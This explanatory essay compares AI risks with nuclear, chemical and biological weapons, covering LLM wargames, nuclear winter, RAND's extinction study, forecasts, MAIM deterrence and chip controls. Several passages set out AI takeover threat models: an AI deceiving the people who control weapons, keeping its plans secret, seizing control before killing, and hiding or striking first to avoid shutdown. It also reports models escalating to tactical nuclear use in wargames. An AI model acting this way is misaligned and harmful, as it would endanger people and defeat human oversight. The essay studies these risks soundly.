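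| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games.

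The famous 95 percent figure is the share of games in which either player used a nuclear weapon at least once. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the figure is not the share of decisions in which a model chose nuclear weapons. No humans played Payne's game, so its results cannot show whether models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) nevertheless accepts as accurate a newspaper headline that the models were more willing to do so than their "human counterparts". Researchers did compare models with national security experts in an earlier simulation of a war between the United States and China, which Payne cites, and found the models more aggressive.

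The rules also encouraged escalation. Players could win outright, and in some scenarios they were told that they would never get another chance. Random accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make things worse. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because an accident replaced a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

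A test with different rules gave very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions about what a country should do in 76 nuclear crises, choosing from five options. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap. Unlike a real crisis, a single question has no opponent who strikes back and no losing position to recover from.

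Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. An official who asks such a model once and gets a confident recommendation can't know whether it would give the same answer again. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, and there were no human answers for comparison.

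### Human control over launches

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

The promise is useful because it rules out the simplest disaster, in which a computer launches the missiles by itself. But it doesn't cover the reports that reach the human who decides. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. Both governments could have kept their promise fully and still fought over the Chinese ship.

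Some governments may also see an advantage in giving a machine control. A threat to retaliate is less convincing if the enemy thinks the leader will lose their nerve or die in the first attack, and a machine would have neither problem. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to ensure it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. North Korea passed a law in 2022 requiring an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but the law doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would carry it out.

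## Could AI kill more people than these weapons could?

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, by one widely cited estimate. A superintelligence might kill everyone, and it could use nuclear weapons or diseases to do it, so its worst case is at least as bad as the worst case for those weapons. But nobody has shown that it could succeed, and estimates of the probability vary widely.

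### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If enough of them merged into firestorms, the rising air could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the clouds. Rain clears soot from the lower air fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years and block sunlight. The land would then cool and crops would fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call this a nuclear winter.

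*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes. CBS News reported the results for the smallest and largest wars.

| War lasting a week | Soot | Killed by the weapons | Killed by famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 weapons, such as between India and Pakistan | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
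| 4,400 weapons, such as between the United States, its allies and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | More than 5 billion |

In the larger war, famine kills about 14 times as many people as the weapons do. These figures assume that countries stop trading food. Canada and much of Europe would have the highest starvation rates, and countries such as Argentina and Australia the lowest, according to CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022).

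The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would rise that high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly don't. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, because a severe nuclear winter would make striking first suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. But he accepts that the uncertainties are real.

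A committee of scientists reviewed the research for the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and didn't take sides. It said that countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the table. The committee's remit excluded radioactive fallout, which might also kill people. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

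The famine study estimates that roughly a billion people would still be alive two years after even the larger war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with anything else. Some experts disagree. According to Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, François Diaz-Maurin, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks an all-out nuclear war could easily destroy humanity. In a recent book, Brian Toon and Alan Robock, who helped write the famine study, compare possible human extinction with the extinction of the dinosaurs, according to the Bulletin's *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026). But by their own study's figures, something else, such as fighting over the remaining food, would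 have to kill the last billion people.

### What limits a pandemic

To wipe out humanity, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The worst known case is the arrival of European diseases in the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that these diseases killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population. That took many epidemics, and millions of people still survived.

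A disease that infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 800,000 alive. In practice it wouldn't infect everyone, because people would isolate themselves as soon as they saw how deadly it was. A disease that spread for a long time before causing symptoms would be more dangerous, since most people might catch it before anyone knew to isolate.

Some biologists worry about an organism that would escape these limits. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made such bacteria, but the scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them.

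### Hunting for survivors

A hostile superintelligence could plan, so it might search for survivors, which a virus or a nuclear winter does not do. This is the main reason to think it could be deadlier than an accident involving the same weapon.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 isolated communities each have a 1 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe. On average 100 will survive, and if each has a few hundred people, humanity will probably recover. But if an opponent finds those 100 and attacks them again, and each again has a 1 percent chance of surviving, on average only one will be left. After a third such attack, the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 percent.

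An AI opponent would have to be able to keep attacking. But it would run on computers that need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them, and the first attack would have killed most of those people.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, a small team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

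| Route | What an AI would have to achieve | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Deceive the people who control the weapons, take control of them itself, or use a role in launch decisions that a government had given it | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Obtain or design pathogens, produce and spread them, then kill the communities that had isolated themselves | Unclear how likely, but possible |
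| Heating the planet | Get factories to make huge amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases without anyone realising why | A real extinction threat, but unclear how AI would bring it about |

Vermeer thinks people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The third route is to release industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet too hot for people.

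The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant machinery, the ability to persuade people to help it and keep its secret, and a way to keep running after everyone had died. Present AI clearly lacks the last. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

Combining the routes would make extinction easier. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as saying that a disease wouldn't have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived. A small surviving population might also die out later in a natural disaster that a larger one would have survived.

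Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and couldn't happen by accident, but that worrying about it isn't absurd. He opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the dangerous gases, improve monitoring for new diseases and pay for research on AI safety.

### Taking control first

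The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, thinks RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. It argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill people later, by any method and over any length of time.

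The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already invaded, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and allied armies eventually freed the country. The essay also doesn't explain how an AI without an army would force a surrender, beyond suggesting that it might manipulate the public or hire people with stolen money.

Still, two of RAND's four requirements would be much easier to meet if an AI already controlled governments and industry. It could have people build the robots and power stations it needed to run without them, and it wouldn't have to hide what the factories were making.

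RAND's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate is also weaker if an AI takes control first. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe how an AI might change the Earth's environment for its own purposes without caring whether people survive. Humans have wiped out many species this way, usually by clearing the land they lived on. RAND is probably right that an AI couldn't cause human extinction by accident while people could still stop it.

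### Weapons that nobody has imagined

RAND's three routes all use technology that people already understand. A superintelligence might discover something worse. In 2019 Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance.

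Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. If a cheap weapon can destroy a city and a few people in every million would use it, ordinary laws and punishments aren't enough.

The physicist Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls such inventions "recipes for ruin" and thinks superintelligence is very likely to find some. He begins with Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The bomb's designers thought only one of its two forms of lithium, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 did too. The extra 9 megatons were about 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

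Nielsen points out that in 1946 physicists had also checked whether a hydrogen bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life. They correctly calculated that it wouldn't. The two cases show that experts can be badly wrong about a new weapon, but can sometimes rule out the worst outcome before they build the weapon.

The refrigerant gases called CFCs are a better example of an unexpected danger, because nobody meant them to be destructive. Companies began selling them around 1930 because they were safer to handle than the alternatives, and scientists didn't realise until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. There was time to correct the mistake because the damage built up slowly.

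Nielsen fears that superintelligence would leave less time to build defences. If it makes discoveries ten or a hundred times faster, it will find dangers faster too, while defences will still depend on laws, factories and public cooperation. He compares this with fire. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and alarms, rather than making matches safe. Likewise, he thinks making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because an obedient AI could still discover a terrible weapon that somebody could use.

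A superintelligence could also speed up the search for defences. Nielsen mentions research on wearable devices that would detect a germ and help the body respond. But a defence has to reach everyone who needs it, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature permit cheap recipes for ruin. Nielsen accepts that people's intuitions about this differ, depending largely on what they have studied.

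### What forecasters were asked

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse. He put the total risk at one in six. These figures were his own judgements, and he meant them to show only the rough size of each risk. Critics think his figure for engineered pandemics is too high.

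In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate about events in the near future, to forecast and debate the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

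| Forecaster | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

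The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of such a catastrophe gives about a one in six chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 for nuclear war. The experts' figures give one in four for AI and one in 15 for nuclear war. Dividing one median by another is crude, but both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

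These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest. Opinion was also divided in a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. Between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was worded.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds, and could see one another's reasons and change their answers. On average they gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would cause a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 percent or more.

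In that study, a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people. So the 21.5 percent isn't the chance that AI kills a million people, and it isn't comparable with Ord's 10 percent.

Paul Christiano pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would be in charge the way humans are today, and that even a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person fighting the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lecture series is named, said at the same event that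 superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Over three years, he puts it near 50 percent if AI companies don't act to prevent it (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). If the two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, the chance that such a system would take over is about 30 percent by his estimates.

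An AI takeover would not necessarily involve mass killing. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he doesn't say in that passage how many. Wells goes further, saying in his subtitle that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano knows the technology very well, but his view is one person's forecast, and most people who work on nuclear war have never had to estimate anything like it.

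### Eight decades of experience

Forecasts of nuclear war can draw on a long record. Scientists know what the weapons do, governments have rough counts of them, and historians have studied the crises in which someone nearly used one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The 81 years without a nuclear war make an annual risk much above 3.6 percent unlikely, since even at 3.6 percent the chance of getting through them without one would be only about 5 percent (0.964^81). But we can't tell from this record whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. At 1 percent a year, a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not, while at 0.01 percent the chance is about one in 100. The calculation also assumes that the annual risk has stayed the same, which it surely hasn't.

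Nobody has any experience with superintelligence, so forecasters have to argue from present AI systems, from theory, or from loose comparisons such as human conquest. This lack of evidence doesn't suggest that the danger is either small or large. But one good argument or experiment could greatly change a 10 percent forecast for AI, whereas most new evidence about nuclear war would change the estimates much less.

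### Counting the same pandemic twice

Comparisons between AI and other weapons can also count one event under two headings. As AI becomes more useful to biologists, including malicious ones, this will matter more. Suppose that over the next century there is:

- a 3 percent chance that someone uses AI to create a catastrophic pandemic
- a 1 percent chance that someone creates one without AI
- a 6 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe in some other way.

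Suppose a report on AI puts the risk from AI at 9 percent, and a report on biology puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 4 percent. Both figures could be correct, but adding them would give 13 percent when the true total is 10 percent, because both include the 3 percent risk of an engineered pandemic involving AI.

The choice of heading also affects how much worse AI looks than biology, even though the underlying risks are the same. If we count the AI-made pandemic only as a pandemic, AI looks one and a half times as dangerous as biology (6 percent against 4). If we count it only as an AI catastrophe, AI looks nine times as dangerous (9 percent against 1). A nuclear war that began with a false report from a chatbot could raise the same problem.

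Ord mostly avoided this problem by limiting his AI estimate to systems whose goals conflict with ours. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted biological weapon could belong under two of their headings. Because their risks overlap, nobody can combine the probabilities as if the risks were independent. Doing so for the 18 risks that the experts put at 10 percent or more would give at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 (1 − 0.9^18).

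### Harm that builds up

All these estimates leave out harm that has no clear beginning. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They expected it to do damage through a series of failures in the systems people depend on, not in one sudden blow. According to *Today's AI Threat*, CISAC's summary of the essay, they thought AI was already doing such damage by spreading disinformation, dividing the public and weakening democracy. They also feared that comparing AI with a nuclear attack would encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

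Most of the deaths in the nuclear winter famine study happen far from any explosion. Similarly, an estimate that counted only people killed directly by an AI could miss most of its victims. For example, if electricity companies let AI run their networks for 20 years, few of their staff might still know how to run them by hand. A fault that engineers could once have fixed in an hour might then cut off power for weeks, and with it water, hospitals and food deliveries. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if their power and food supplies broke down.

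People can correct a false story or retrain engineers, but they can't stop soot in the stratosphere from blocking sunlight. The essay's examples also fall far short of mass death, and it's hard to say how much of the damage to democracy is due to AI. Gradual harm gives people more chances to stop it, but they may not notice it if each step saves money and the previous one did no obvious harm.

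## Would the measures that restrain these weapons restrain AI?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. By 2023 governments had destroyed all their declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. Threats of retaliation, the scarcity of bomb material, inspections and a widespread horror of these weapons all helped. Similar measures could restrain AI as long as developers need tens of thousands of scarce chips in a few enormous buildings. They would do much less to restrain a finished model that somebody has copied, and threats may not work at all against an AI system that nobody controls.

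### Mutual assured destruction

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons, some of them hidden in submarines, that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It is a form of deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects that attacking would do it more harm than good.

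Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, because the punishment is so large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 100 from a successful first strike and lose 10,000 if the other side retaliated. Even if the chance of retaliation is only 2 percent, the attacker would lose 102 on average (0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −102).

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make the threat of nuclear retaliation believable. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable provocation. The victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, will still have weapons afterwards and can be confident that they will reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Petrov's false alarm shows that the real system has never fully met these conditions.

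### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted the idea for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect that rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

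The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Next, hackers or blackmailed employees might secretly spoil the training of its models. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

For this to work, each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing, damage their projects and make clear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss these steps in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI projects would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments couldn't spy on or sabotage the projects.

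MAIM has a similar name to MAD but works in almost the opposite way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Critics ask how a country would retaliate or know whom to blame, but Hendrycks and Khoja say these questions don't matter because a wrecked data centre is out of action whoever wrecked it.

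That answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, but without retaliation the punishment is much smaller. If superintelligence would be worth 100 to the country that built it, the project costs 10, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it, racing is still worth a try (0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10). Some of Mazarr's colleagues at RAND similarly argued that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race, because protecting its data centres would take money and time that it could have spent on research. This is a reasonable argument for using sabotage to slow AI down, but a weaker one for using it as a deterrent.

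Another problem with the comparison with Iran is that Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, while the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government which feared for its sovereignty might instead accept the risk of nuclear war. If experts can't tell which risk China's leaders would choose, an American president probably couldn't either.

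### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that no country should allow an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. But a company can approach that point gradually. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and there may never be a particular day when human researchers stop mattering. A country could therefore move toward recursion without ever giving its rivals an obvious reason to launch missiles.

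Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be before they responded with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threshold. But an enemy has to decide to attack a power grid, whereas a company might automate its research one routine task at a time without anyone deciding to cross a line.

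Rivals would also have trouble seeing how far a project had got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. American spies might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and concluding that it was about to build superintelligence.

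Experts disagree about whether the attacks are feasible. Mazarr and two colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the job is much smaller, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground. Both could be right, because a single attack might interrupt one training run, but stopping a country's AI industry for years would take a war.

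Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts and gives his own rough odds for each:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60 percent chance that, in that case, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down.

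Multiplying these guesses gives about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), which shows how much has to go as planned. The first of them may also be optimistic for now, because according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and don't see a decisive moment coming. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even a successful arrangement would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide.

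Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects hard to destroy by dispersing and protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that could survive an attack. Protecting AI projects in this way is closer to MAD, in which safety came from weapons that the enemy couldn't eliminate, and is incompatible with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country faces sudden defeat. If it arrived suddenly, well-protected data centres would help whichever country built it first.

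The United States hasn't clearly chosen either approach. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) described the lack of an AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap. It recommended threatening sanctions and other penalties against countries that steal American models or attack American data centres. Such threats would discourage the kind of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### Threatening the AI itself

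All these threats are aimed at governments. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that they probably would not work on an AI system outside human control, because sanctions and lawsuits would not deter it and even force might not reach all its copies. But the paper describes such an AI as self-preserving, which would give it something to lose. A superintelligence would also understand a threat at least as well as a human leader does. The difficulty is finding a threat that people could carry out and that would give the AI a reason to behave.

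Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only when that person believes you won't shoot if they stop. People would presumably shut down or retrain an AI system as soon as they caught it disobeying. A system that expects this gains nothing by giving itself up and has strong reason to hide or to act first. The system might also persuade the people who would carry out the threat that they had misunderstood it.

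Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to AI. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to war. For example, suppose people and an AI system are competing for resources worth 100, and each side would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 30 from fighting (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both would do better with an equal split, which gives each 50.

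Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. Suppose the AI and people are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 80 percent and people put theirs at 70 percent, the AI expects 60 from fighting and people expect 50. Those add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war against AI before.

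A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. If each side has an even chance of winning a fight today but the AI will have a 95 percent chance next year, it could then demand at least 75, leaving people with 25 at most. People would do better to fight now, when they can expect 30. The AI could promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

Goldstein's recommendations include measuring AI systems' abilities better and limiting how fast those abilities grow. He restricts his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. A superintelligence might be so much stronger than people that it would have no need to negotiate with them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise notes that deals between people tend to hold when neither side is sure of winning, which might not be the case with a sufficiently intelligent AI.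 Deterrence is therefore most promising against people who might build or release a dangerous system, and against AI systems still weak enough that people could defeat them.

### Plutonium and chips

Instead of threatening a country that wants a bomb, other countries can try to stop it from getting the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes a first bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which it calls a "significant quantity". Some physicists think a skilled designer could manage with less, but the amount needed doesn't shrink every year, because the laws of physics limit it.

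The computing power needed for AI does shrink. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in four years, even if chips got no better. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) concludes that a "significant quantity" of computing power would always be changing.

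How long limits on chips would help depends on the danger. If a certain level of AI is enough to help someone make a virus, the limits can only delay the day when a small group can train it. But a shortage of chips would hold back a country that wants the strongest AI in the world for longer, because its competitors would have the same improved methods and more chips.

In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has no counterpart to plutonium. They describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They accept that chips come closest, but they expect Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips eventually, and think export controls give those companies a strong reason to try. If free models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, many users won't need the best chips.

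Advocates of chip controls reply that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are at least physical objects, and that very few companies can make them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises this argument from Girish Sastry and colleagues. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Uranium, by contrast, is mined in more than a dozen countries, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kahn and Horowitz therefore make nuclear materials sound easier to control than they have been, though they are probably right that the chip makers' dominance won't last.

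Chip controls can also tolerate more leaks than controls on plutonium. The world has more than 500 tonnes of plutonium separated from used fuel, and a bomb needs less than one part in 60,000 of it. Losing track of that much could be a disaster, but the same fraction of the world's AI chips would hardly help anyone train a leading model. Hendrycks and his co-authors nevertheless want governments to treat advanced chips much like fissile material, with licences for sales and records of where the chips go.

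In 2025, Kahn and Horowitz cited reports that large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China. The US Justice Department has since charged several people with smuggling such chips there. Nvidia says it complies with export controls. There is no reliable public count of the smuggled chips. No government wants to increase sales of plutonium, but the US government has wavered about which chips to forbid and has moved to let China buy Nvidia's H200.

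### Copied models

Someone who steals a trained model doesn't need many chips, because running a copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so nothing goes missing from the owner's inventory, as it would if plutonium were stolen. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

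Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. But the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium, and didn't test the bomb until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights, by contrast, gets the finished product. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, acknowledge that the danger of such theft has no direct nuclear parallel.

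Companies also give weights away, some to attract customers or help researchers. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that anyone could download many models only one generation behind the best. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that nobody can recall weights after their release. Controls on chips therefore mainly delay people who want to train a new model or run very large numbers of copies, and can do little to stop a single criminal from using a model already on his computer.

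### Three kinds of treaty

States promise not to make certain weapons partly because they can check whether others keep the same promise. How well they can check varies greatly between weapons.

| Weapons | Main treaty, with the year it took effect | Routine inspections | A country that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | IAEA inspectors measure declared material and use seals and cameras | Iraq, which ran a secret bomb programme until 1991 |
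| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Inspectors visit declared plants and watched countries destroy their stockpiles | Syria, which used sarin after joining in 2013 |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | The Soviet Union, whose secret programme employed tens of thousands of people |

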